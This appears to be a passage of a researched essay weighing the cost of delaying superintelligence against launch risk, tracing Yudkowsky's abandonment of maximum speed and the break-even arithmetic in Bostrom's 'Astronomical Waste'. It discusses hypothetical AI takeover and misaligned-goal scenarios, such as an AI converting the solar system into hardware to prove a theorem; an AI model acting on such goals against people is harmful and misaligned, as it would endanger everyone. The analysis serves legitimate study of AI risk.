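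Some people who build AI expect much faster progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten, according to The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. In November 2026, he spoke of his father, who died of a disease shortly before a cure was found, and hoped that fewer families would "miss a cure by a few years". This is the argument about lives lost to delay, applied to one patient. Amodei acknowledged that trials would still take time.

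He was speaking on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and drug company executives who doubt him have a commercial interest too. Narasimhan has ties to both sides, since he also sits on Anthropic's board. His later forecast, in Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, was again modest. He predicted that within a decade, developing a drug would take about eight years, and perhaps 12 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials would win approval, instead of 8. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved a drug from any of the companies built around AI, according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*.

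None of this evidence is about superintelligence, which might predict patients' responses accurately enough for shorter trials to suffice. The chemist Michael Levitt told an audience in Shanghai that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients. A superintelligence might build a good model of patients, but it would probably need measurements from living people, some of which take years to collect. Trials of treatments for ageing could be especially slow if regulators wanted proof that people lived longer.

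### What a slow rollout changes

If cures always came five years after superintelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year would still delay the cures by a year, and the delay would cause as many deaths as if there were no lag. The same is usually true if the cures roll out gradually. Suppose superintelligence would eventually prevent 57 million deaths a year, and preventable deaths would fall to zero in a straight line over twenty years. About 570 million people would still die of preventable causes during those two decades. If superintelligence arrived a year later, the whole decline would begin and end a year later, and an extra 57 million people would die, the same number as if the cures had reached everybody on the first day.

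The loss from delay is smaller if something other than superintelligence limits how fast new treatments spread, and that limit eases during the delay. For example, governments could spend the extra year training nurses and building clinics, so the treatments would spread faster when they arrived. Less capable AI could also lower the death rate in the meantime. Bostrom, like den Otter in 1998, sees less reason to hurry if people can overcome ageing without superintelligence.

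### Preventing deaths and postponing them

Medicine can only postpone death. Even at the mortality rate Bostrom assumes for a world with superintelligence, about 0.07 per cent a year, half of all people would die within a thousand years. Curing a child of meningitis still saves a life, even though the child will eventually die. But a count of deaths doesn't measure how much longer the people saved would live.

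A treatment that gave everyone who was about to die another five years would stop deaths for five years, after which they would resume at about the old rate. If it arrived a day late, 170,000 people would lose five years each, or 850,000 years of life in total. If the treatment instead gave them the 1,400 years that Bostrom's hazard implies, the same delay would lose about 240 million years of life, though the day's death toll would still be 170,000.

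Curing diseases one at a time may be closer to the five-year treatment. A woman of 85 who recovers from cancer is still at high risk of a stroke, heart failure or dementia, because ageing makes all of them more likely. Gaining centuries would require a treatment that reversed ageing, and success against particular diseases is only weak evidence that such a treatment is possible.

### Whether the outcome is good

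A superintelligence that killed nobody might still fail to save people. Its owners might sell cures that few could afford, or use the machine to gain power and neglect medicine. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent whatever the date, a day's delay would lose an expected 124,000 lives, which is 80 per cent of the daily toll of 155,000.

Doubt about the outcome makes building superintelligence quickly less valuable, but it isn't by itself a reason to wait, even when the risk from launching is large. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of killing everyone this year and would have the same chance next year, waiting only adds a year of ordinary deaths. The risk might be a reason never to build it, but it is a reason to build it later only if it will fall in the meantime.

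### What a year of waiting has to achieve

The following calculation of how far the risk must fall is this report's own. About 8.2 billion people were alive in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths, or 0.76 per cent of that population.

Let *p* be the launch risk now, *q* the launch risk after a year's wait, and *d* the share of people who die during that year. If developers launch now, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *p*. If they wait, it is (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*), because people have to survive both the year and the launch. Waiting breaks even when

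(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p*,

which means that the launch risk has to fall by

*p* − *q* = *d*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *d*).

If the launch risk is 10 per cent and *d* is 0.76 per cent, waiting a year saves more of the living than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.69 percentage points, to below about 9.31 per cent.

Launching now saves 7.38 billion people on average. If developers wait a year and the risk is still 10 per cent, they save about 56 million fewer than by launching now. If the risk has fallen to 9 per cent, they save about 26 million more than by launching now.

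The required reduction depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Launch risk now | Reduction needed to justify a year's wait | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 percentage points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 percentage points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.69 percentage points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.61 percentage points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 percentage points | 0.8% |

If the launch risk is already below 0.76 per cent, waiting a year can't save lives overall, because even removing the risk entirely would save fewer people than die during the year. If the risk is 50 per cent, removing less than a hundredth of it is enough to make the wait worthwhile.

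The equation assumes that the launch either kills everyone or immediately saves everyone still alive, that the arrival moves by a full year, and that no other catastrophe intervenes. Changing some of these assumptions makes little difference. If people still died after a successful launch, at Bostrom's rate of 0.07 per cent a year, the required reduction would be 0.62 percentage points rather than 0.69. If instead each year of waiting carried a one in a thousand chance that a war or an engineered disease killed everyone, it would be 0.78.

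The moral assumptions matter more. The calculation gives every person equal weight, whatever their age and however many years they would gain. If superintelligence added only twenty years to a life, a 30-year-old killed by the launch would lose far more than an 85-year-old who died waiting, so a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. The calculation also treats the certain loss of 62 million people as equally bad as a 0.76 per cent chance of losing all 8.2 billion. Many people would consider the second worse, especially those who count future generations, as Bostrom did in 2003.

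Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research would reduce the launch risk. Bostrom's simpler models of the best launch date assume that research removes a constant fraction of the risk each year, while his more detailed ones let the pace change between stages of development. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, people now alive break even on a year's wait when research removes about 7 per cent of that risk. Waiting is better for them if researchers can remove a tenth of it in a year, which lowers it to 9 per cent, but launching is better if researchers can remove only a thirtieth, which lowers it to about 9.7 per cent.

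A delay might even increase the risk. Bostrom points out that a pause could drive the work underground or towards less scrupulous developers. A year's delay would then mean another year of deaths from ordinary causes, followed by a more dangerous launch.

The toll of 170,000 deaths a day determines how many lives a year's delay would lose. Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the launch risk, and the toll is no evidence about that. Two people can accept the same toll and reach opposite conclusions because one expects the year's safety work to achieve more than the other does.

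## Why did Yudkowsky give up the case for maximum speed?

Yudkowsky continued to think of death as an evil that technology should end. He first changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do to people. About two years later, he also changed his mind about how hard it would be to build one that treated them well. Between these changes, he took the danger seriously but still wanted to hurry.

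### The premise that failed

Yudkowsky's case for speed in the late 1990s rested on the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and then do it. But knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. Suppose programmers give a machine the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and it calculates that it would succeed sooner by turning the solar system into computer hardware. It might predict that people would call this monstrous, but the prediction would stop it only if its design made it care, and learning more moral philosophy would not make it care. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of several 2008 essays about his younger self, Yudkowsky traces his error to an unexamined assumption that whatever is right must also be an argument that compels every possible mind.

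If a superintelligence can lack good goals, the risk of launching it depends on how well its builders have chosen and specified its goals, which may take time. A year's delay would only have added a year of deaths under Yudkowsky's old premise, but if the builders need that year to get the goals right, the delay can save more people than die during it.

In December 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that his mistake had begun as a reaction to his parents and others, who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about humans, and in defending himself he came to assume that intelligence and benevolence went together in AIs too. But even if more intelligent people do tend to be kinder, they all have evolved brains and human upbringings. An AI might have neither, so the same may not be true of AIs.

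### The first doubt

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

At the time, Yudkowsky thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, which meant that nobody could have a legitimate reason to oppose the project. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he then realized that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life was meaningless. He could reply that if life was meaningless, nothing was right, including respecting their preference. But such people would still have a motive to support a rival project that promised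 to spare them, and he found the idea of fighting over the Singularity unbearable. He also did not want to take money under false pretences from Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would presumably prefer to live.

So he began to design a fallback morality, which the AI would use if it failed to discover a purpose by reasoning alone. He regarded this as a patch for an unlikely case, but it made him ask for the first time how a programmer could write a morality into a machine instead of leaving the machine to find one.

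Yudkowsky could easily have dropped the question. He has since heard others dismiss it by saying that humanity may soon wipe itself out, so there is no time to spare. If he had said the same in 2000, his belief in the need for speed would have kept him from finding the mistake it was based on.

Yudkowsky told this story eight years later, to teach a lesson about following up small doubts, and he may have remembered his thoughts in a neater order than they occurred. He had certainly taken up the problem by the summer after the events he describes, when he published a work of more than 200 pages on it.

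### Wanting safety and speed in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has far surpassed them. He no longer expected benevolence to appear by itself. He argued that an AI would not spontaneously become selfish or hungry for power, because in humans these traits are complicated products of evolution. Human altruism is complicated too, and he wanted programmers to transfer it deliberately.

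Yudkowsky kept some of his earlier confidence. He expected the programmers to make moral mistakes, but he thought that an AI that wanted to be friendly could find and correct them, much as a child can outgrow its parents' errors. The programmers would therefore have to make the AI want to be friendly, but could leave many of the details to it. The task seemed manageable to him, and he predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI.

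He also proposed safeguards against an AI that improved itself too quickly. The AI would count its own improvements, stop after 50,000 if no programmer had been watching, and shut itself down at 51,000. But he wanted any pause to be short, so that a careless competitor could not take the lead during it.

Yudkowsky's main argument against delay was that faster computers make it easier to build an AI but no easier to give it good goals. Brute force can take the place of understanding, so the longer the world waits, the less skill it takes to build an AI, until any good hacker might do it, or someone might do it by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first becomes feasible. The argument shows that nobody should put off research on friendliness. But researchers might still gain by continuing that research and launching later, because people can learn more about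 a problem even if faster hardware doesn't simplify it.

He also did not believe that governments could hold the technology back. In 2000, the programmer Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that there was no "we" capable of such a decision, and that a ban would leave AI to states or groups that cared less about safety. He expected regulators to require crude rules that sounded absolute and would not work. He thought the best policy was to choose which technology should arrive first and accelerate it.

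He warned that people who panic about one risk may run into a larger one. They may reject a plan with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction. The overall risk of the second plan is 85.5 per cent. His arithmetic is right, but the numbers are only an illustration, and a reader who thought that building AI carried the 90 per cent risk would draw the opposite lesson.

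Yudkowsky also gave a rule for when to launch an AI. Ideally, people would wait until it was plainly more trustworthy than any human. In practice, they might launch it with less testing if waiting another day would reduce the launch risk by much less than the risk of a disaster that day from nanotechnological weapons, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI.

This test has the same form as the break-even condition for a year's wait, but it counts the risk of worldwide catastrophe instead of ordinary deaths. Suppose the launch risk is 10 per cent and each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A year's wait is then worthwhile only if it cuts the launch risk by at least about 4.7 percentage points, nearly half. To make up for ordinary deaths alone, it would have to cut the risk by only 0.69 points. Fear of catastrophe therefore gave Yudkowsky a far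 stronger reason to hurry than the daily death toll could have. His rule leaves out ordinary deaths, though one of his short descriptions of what Friendly AI was for included the elimination of involuntary death.

Yudkowsky also thought there was little time left. In July 2001 he wrote that he expected everything to be settled within a decade, or by 2020 if something unexpected caused a delay. He said the new technologies might kill people or save them, but that either would happen before 2030.

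### Why he stopped in 2002

Yudkowsky dates his change of plan to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls reaching a new understanding of optimisation, the process by which a mind steers the world towards a goal. He then realised that the AI he had proposed in 1997, to the extent that the proposal was coherent enough to do anything, would have killed him and everyone else. He concluded that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code.

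Yudkowsky had known since 2000 that an AI might need a morality built into it, and the essay is largely about why he continued anyway. Part of the reason was status. People in the field respected researchers who had code, or who needed only money to begin writing it, but not those who said they did not yet know how. He may also have been reluctant to lose momentum towards the Singularity. But he thinks he continued mainly because he did not believe, emotionally, that the project could fail. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. Even when he accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he assumed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would turn out well.

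Yudkowsky's writing from 2001 is consistent with this recollection, though no document can show how real the danger of failure felt to him. In *Creating Friendly AI* he stated that failure could have arbitrarily bad consequences, so he knew about the danger. He also hoped to look back on a victory that had never been in doubt.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about how hard safety was compared with building an AI, though this gets less attention in the 2008 essay. In 2001 he thought that building an AI at all, on the computers of the day, took more genius than making it friendly. By December 2004 he thought that a self-improving AI would be hard to build, but easier than a friendly one. A careful project can keep up with a careless one if safety adds only a tenth to the work. But if safety is the harder part, a project can win the race only by neglecting it, and a project that does so will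 probably kill everyone. This new estimate would have been enough to justify his change of plan, whatever he felt about the danger.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also addresses the objection that a project which delays to work on safety will lose to one that doesn't. Yudkowsky used to make this objection himself. He answers that even the best project available may kill everyone, because being better than its rivals doesn't make it safe. That is true, but it doesn't refute the objection. If a rival is about to launch an AI with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, people would be better off if someone else first launched one with an 80 per cent chance. Yudkowsky's answer works only if a project that doesn't understand how to make its AI friendly is almost certain to fail. He believed this because he thought friendly designs were a tiny fraction of all possible designs. He compared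 people who asked how he could be sure their projects would fail to someone with a lottery ticket asking how he could be sure it wouldn't win.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made the objection again in the comments. He expected that fully solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness beforehand was unlikely to be the first to build one. He also thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. Another reader answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome is good. Legg's second point is harder to answer, because it suggests that some safety research becomes possible only as AI advances, so an early pause would achieve less than a later one.

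One reader wondered what exactly Yudkowsky had stopped doing, and quoted a passage of his from 9 December 2002. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, but thought they would need at least a hundred million dollars a year to begin and that humanity was not paying enough attention to provide it. Meanwhile, he wrote, "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting faster. The reader could not tell whether he wrote this before or after his change of mind. Either is possible, since he could have stopped rushing to build an AI himself and still worried that others would build one. In 2004 he was still writing that someone had to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unsafe one.

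### The death of his brother

Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda died on 1 November 2004, at the age of nineteen. In an essay that he sent to three transhumanist mailing lists later that month, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote of "a hundred and fifty thousand sentient beings annihilated every day", which he also gave as 55 million a year and 1.8 a second (150,000 a day is closer to 1.7 a second). By his count, the attack on the World Trade Center had killed as many people as die in half an hour, and twenty thousand people had died while he wrote the essay, which is a little over three hours of deaths. He wrote that Yehuda's death had taught him something about what is lost in half a second.

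This restates the old moral premise more forcefully than anything he wrote to the Extropians list about speed. He used to say that he intended to have four living grandparents when the last star in the Milky Way burned out. He now wrote that even if his family reached the Singularity, it would come too late for someone he loved. He gave $1,800 to the Singularity Institute in his brother's memory, and suggested that anyone who objected to the institute support de Grey's Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing.

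When Michael Wilson heard the news, he told Yudkowsky, "We shall have to work faster." Yudkowsky wrote that he welcomed only condolences like that one. Kwame Porter-Robinson replied that they would have to work smarter instead.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's decision two years earlier to give up the case for maximum speed, because there are two ways of getting superintelligence sooner. If the unsolved problem of its goals is what prevents a safe launch, solving that problem a year earlier brings the cures a year earlier, at no extra risk. Launching without solving it also saves time, but by 2004 Yudkowsky expected that to be fatal. The daily deaths remained a reason to do the research on goals quickly, though he did not make this distinction in the essay, which was mainly an expression of grief and anger.

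### Asking everyone to stop

The Institute's stated aim changed along with Yudkowsky's views. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described it as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter. But Yudkowsky still doubted that anyone could hold the technology back. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with John Horgan for *Scientific American*, he imagined a secret project on an island where well-paid researchers could work on AI without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer. He said that even they would face an unknown deadline, because he could not think of a reasonable law that would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

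Yudkowsky now wants governments to attempt a ban on AI development, which he once thought impossible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every person on Earth. MIRI calls for an end to all AI development until someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Its leaders think that the leading companies will otherwise build smarter-than-human AI before then. That expectation helps explain his change of mind. Even a ban that will probably fail may be the best option left for someone who expects to lose the race, though it would be a poor choice for someone who expects to win it with a safe design.

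In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the argument about people who die while the world waits. They agree that a smarter-than-human AI could help to cure cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing far sooner than people could alone. "Delaying superintelligence literally costs lives", they write, or would, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". Yudkowsky mentions that he was an accelerationist himself for several years before he recognised that alignment does not happen automatically.

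Yudkowsky and Soares's reply depends on their estimate of the launch risk. At the present death rate, about 14 per cent of the people now alive would die during a twenty-year wait, and somewhat more in practice because they would be getting older. If launching now has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, the wait saves lives if it brings the risk below about 94 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the same wait loses lives even if it removes the risk completely. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that someone who doesn't believe a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone has a different disagreement with them. They direct their argument at people who think it probably would and want to take the gamble anyway.

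They also deny that the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, and they would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built such minds. Bostrom replied in 2026 that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, but that applies to a permanent ban, not to the delay they propose. Still, someone who is eighty today may die before the delay ends.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend other ways of staying alive for people who are already old or ill. Researchers can keep developing gene therapy and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and narrow medical AI systems can help. People can also arrange to have their brains preserved after death, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain. If they are right, someone whose brain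 is well preserved loses little if superintelligence arrives later.

No one has yet revived a preserved brain, and very few people have had theirs preserved. In 2004 Yudkowsky estimated that cryonics organisations had together preserved as many people as die in one minute, which is about a hundred. Preservation also has to begin soon after death. Nobody identified Yehuda's body for three days, so preservation could not have saved him.

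Yudkowsky and Soares also object that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families. This objection does not depend on the exact size of the risk, and it is a strong one against a company that takes the gamble on everyone's behalf. It would be weaker if people had been told the odds and had voted to go ahead, but the launch would still endanger those who voted against it and children too young to vote.

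## How did Bostrom's 2003 paper get from the cost of delay to a priority on safety?

Yudkowsky gave up on maximum speed once he expected a careless launch to kill everyone. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom prioritized safety without estimating how dangerous superintelligence would be, and the word "superintelligence" doesn't appear in the body of the paper. He started with a loss from delay far larger than the deaths that transhumanists had counted, then argued that a slight change in the risk of extinction outweighs that loss.

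The seven-page paper, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, is about advanced technology in general. It opens by describing suns that light empty rooms and energy that disappears into black holes. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, so a civilisation that spreads into space a century late can't make up the lost century later.

### How many lives a delay prevents

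Bostrom took his first estimate from *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, a 2002 paper by Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade. Ćirković estimated how many human lives humanity forgoes by delaying the settlement of the Local Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Its stars give off at least 10<sup>12</sup> times as much light as the Sun. The energy they release in a century could process about 5 × 10<sup>70</sup> bits if the computers ran at the temperature of empty space. Ćirković assumed that a future civilisation could use a tenth of that energy and that a human being amounts to 10<sup>23</sup> bits, a figure he took from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dividing a tenth of the total bits by the bits per person gives 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> lives for each century of delay.

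The last step is doubtful because Dyson's figure was for the complexity of a single moment of human awareness, lasting about a second. The result would then be a number of seconds of awareness, and the number of hundred-year lives would be closer to 10<sup>37</sup>.

Ćirković concluded that people should start spreading into space early. He warned that, by being too cautious about space, humanity might already have lost a substantial share of all the experience it could have had. He knew Bostrom's work on existential risk, but he treated the risk as a further reason to hurry, since a civilisation that has not yet spread into space is easier to destroy.

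Bostrom thought 10<sup>46</sup> was too generous for a lower bound, because no known technology could use all that energy. He made two estimates of his own for the same region, which he called the Virgo Supercluster. One assumes that computers can run conscious minds and that each star would power a planet-sized computer built with nanotechnology. The other assumes that people remain biological and that each star supports about ten billion of them, slightly more than Earth's current population.

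| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Computing power per star, in operations a second | 10<sup>42</sup> | – |
| Computing power per mind, in operations a second | 10<sup>17</sup> | – |
| People alive at one time, per star | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| People alive at one time, all stars | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
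| Lives lost per century of delay | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

Yudkowsky used the same figure of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for a brain in his 1996 letter. Bostrom thought that simulating a person's surroundings would not take much more. To get from people alive at one time to lives per century, he must have assumed that each life lasts about a hundred years, though he doesn't say so. Dividing by the roughly 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives the last row. Bostrom rounds these results to "about 10<sup>29</sup>" and "over 10<sup>13</sup>".

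Some popular accounts give a larger number for biological humans. The video *An animated introduction to longtermism feat Robert Miles* puts the loss at 100 trillion lives per second of delay, probably from an earlier version of the paper. Bostrom's current text has ten trillion, and his inputs give about 32 trillion.

The estimate for simulated minds is 10<sup>15</sup> times the estimate for biological humans, but Bostrom writes that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide decent conditions.

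A person doesn't have to be a utilitarian to regard the loss as enormous. Someone might value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, and think that people who lack them are badly off however happy they feel. That person will still see an immense loss, provided they don't count a good life for less because many others also have good lives, or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks even these conditions can be relaxed. For example, a person who values diversity may think that each additional billion people adds less than the one before, but will reach the same conclusion if a significant part of what they value still adds up across people.

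This argument supports speed much more strongly than the death toll does. An inventor whose work brought the settlement of space forward by one second would add more lives than anyone could save through ordinary charity. Bostrom says there appears to be a utilitarian case for "the greatest possible urgency of technological development", but that case leaves out the chance that humanity never settles space.

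### Why a small change in risk outweighs a long delay

Bostrom's central claim is that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He does not derive this figure, but a short derivation is enough to support it.

Let *p* be the probability that humanity eventually settles space, *T* the number of years for which it could flourish there if it started at once, and *v* the value of each of those years. The expected value of the future is *pvT*. Now suppose that some precaution raises the probability by a small amount Δ but delays the start by *D* years. The expected value becomes (*p* + Δ)*v*(*T* − *D*). The precaution breaks even when

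(*p* + Δ)*v*(*T* − *D*) = *pvT*,

which means that the longest delay worth accepting is

*D* = *T*Δ / (*p* + Δ).

If the future lasts a billion years (*T*) and the precaution raises the probability from 99 to 100 per cent, the delay *D* is ten million years. A one-point rise from a lower starting probability gives a longer delay, because the formula then divides by a smaller number. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom's "over 10 million years" is right whatever the starting probability.

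The next table gives the delay that one percentage point is worth for futures of different lengths:

| Length of the future | If the new probability is 100% | If it is 50% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 20,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 20 million years | 100 million years |

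In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. If the risk is 25 per cent, raising the chance of success from 75 to 76 per cent is worth a delay of about 13 million years. A lower chance of success makes each added percentage point worth a longer delay, because delay sacrifices less expected value when there is a good chance of losing the future anyway.

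The value of a year, *v*, appears on both sides of the break-even equation and cancels, since a larger loss per second makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the number of lives, about which Bostrom was very unsure. On his estimate for simulated minds, a ten-year delay loses 10<sup>37</sup> lives, and a percentage point of a billion-year future is worth 10<sup>43</sup>. For biological humans, the numbers are 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup>. In both cases, the percentage point is worth a million times as much as the ten years.

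The comparison between delay and extinction depends on how long the future would last, because extinction takes away all of it and a delay takes away only a part. A one-year delay loses a billionth of a billion-year future but a thousandth of a thousand-year future, so the case for patience would be a million times weaker if the future were that short. The result also depends on giving distant years nearly full weight. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth only about a year's delay.

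The Effective Altruism Forum's *Astronomical waste* (2023) gives another argument, taken from the researcher Paul Christiano, that the loss from delay is relatively small. The universe has existed for about ten billion years, so one would not expect its resources to run down by much more than one part in ten billion each year. If humanity left them unused for a decade, it would then lose perhaps a billionth of what it could attain. A 0.1 per cent risk of extinction over the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, again a million times as much. This estimate relies on the age of the universe and the slow pace of its expansion and decline, and does not require counting stars or minds.

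A delay must reduce risk far more to benefit people now alive than to satisfy a total utilitarian. At a launch risk of 10 per cent, a year's wait benefits people now alive only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.69 percentage points. A total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future would accept the same wait for a reduction of 0.00000009 percentage points, less than a seven-millionth as much.

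Bostrom slightly overstates his case when he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on the date. An invention that brought the date forward by a year and added one in a trillion to the risk of never settling space would still be worthwhile. But nobody can measure risks that finely, and almost anything that speeds up a powerful technology could change the risk by more than one in a billion. So in practice he could still say that a standard utilitarian should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which disputes the ranking, notes that Bostrom made the claim for risk-neutral total utilitarians, who value a one per cent chance of a good outcome at exactly a hundredth of the outcome's value.

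### When safety requires speed

Bostrom shortens the utilitarian's goal to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" By safety he means, in the abstract's words, "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". Anything that raises that probability improves safety, including finishing some technologies early, so the maxim isn't simply advice to go slowly.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom had already recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, a policy he called differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should arrive before new biological weapons. He counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, since an early one could advise on policy and help defend people against nanotechnology. He wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, unless it was important to reach it by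 uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

Bostrom applied the same thinking in his paper on ethical issues, published in the same year as *Astronomical Waste*, when he advised building superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible. A total utilitarian can ignore the ordinary deaths during a delay, because they are negligible beside the future, but must count the chance that a war or an engineered disease destroys that future in the meantime. Suppose the launch risk is 10 per cent and each year of waiting carries a one in a thousand chance of such a catastrophe. A year's wait is then worthwhile if it cuts the launch risk by more than 0.09 percentage points.

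This is in effect Yudkowsky's 2001 launch rule. He and Bostrom could apply the same test even if they disagreed about the size of those dangers. Of the arguments made in the 1990s, a total utilitarian can therefore still use the one about the race against nanotechnology, if its premises are true, but not the one about the daily death toll.

A total utilitarian also could not accept a delay that never ends. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential disaster because humanity would survive but never realise most of its potential. Waiting ten million years is worthwhile only if humanity survives the wait and then resumes technological development.

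### What changes for people who are already alive

The last part of *Astronomical Waste* considers people who reject the impersonal view. Bostrom describes a person-affecting utilitarian as having obligations primarily to people who exist now or will come to exist. For such a person, extinction is bad only because of its effect on past and present lives. What they should do depends on whether anyone alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space.

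Suppose nobody alive today could live long enough to see space settled. Bostrom estimates that sudden extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 2.4 billion years, the equivalent of 60 million people. That is a large benefit, but comparable to what people might achieve against poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to work out where their own efforts would do the most good, and Bostrom says there is no easy answer. They would also have no special reason to hurry towards settling space, since it would come too late for everyone alive today.

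Bostrom also considered the possibility that some people alive today might live to see it, because a technological singularity could come within their lifetimes or medicine might learn to halt and reverse ageing. He expected many readers to doubt this, and replied that the poor record of technology forecasts should make sceptics less sure of themselves too. He thought that nobody could justify giving such breakthroughs a probability of less than about 1 per cent.

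Even a 1 per cent chance could matter more than the 40 years that extinction would otherwise take away, but this depends on whether one person can make good use of such vast resources. Money adds less and less to a person's well-being once they have enough to live on, and Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means. If the same is true of galaxies, owning one would add little. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it is not obvious that these lose value in the same way. A 1 per cent chance of living a billion years is worth ten million years on average, which is 250,000 times the 40 years lost to extinction.

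On these assumptions, a person-affecting utilitarian has to care about two things that Bostrom calls equally important: humanity avoiding extinction, and people alive today surviving until the benefits arrive. A person's chance of benefiting is roughly the product of these two probabilities, so halving either would halve that chance. Delay lowers the second probability because people die of old age while they wait.

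Speed matters more if only the people alive in 2003 count. About 0.83 per cent of people died that year. If a precaution raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 90 to 91 per cent, it would be worth a delay of about 16 months to people then alive, assuming their death rate stayed the same. A total utilitarian who expected the future to last a billion years would accept a delay of eleven million years for the same precaution, because the acceptable delay would then depend on the length of the future rather than the length of a human life.

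In the abstract, Bostrom says that person-affecting utilitarians should accept "a modified version" of his conclusion, which understates the change. In the body of the paper, he writes that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, but that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age. He doesn't quantify that balance. He does so for existing people in his 2026 paper, and in its opening note he leaves the impersonal analysis for future work that "might never get done".

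He is also less definite about people whose ethics combine utilitarian and other considerations. Whether they agree that safety comes first depends on what else they believe. For example, someone who wants the best future for humanity but also thinks people owe a special duty to their living parents could reasonably give speed more weight than a total utilitarian would.

### What the paper shares with the 1990s argument

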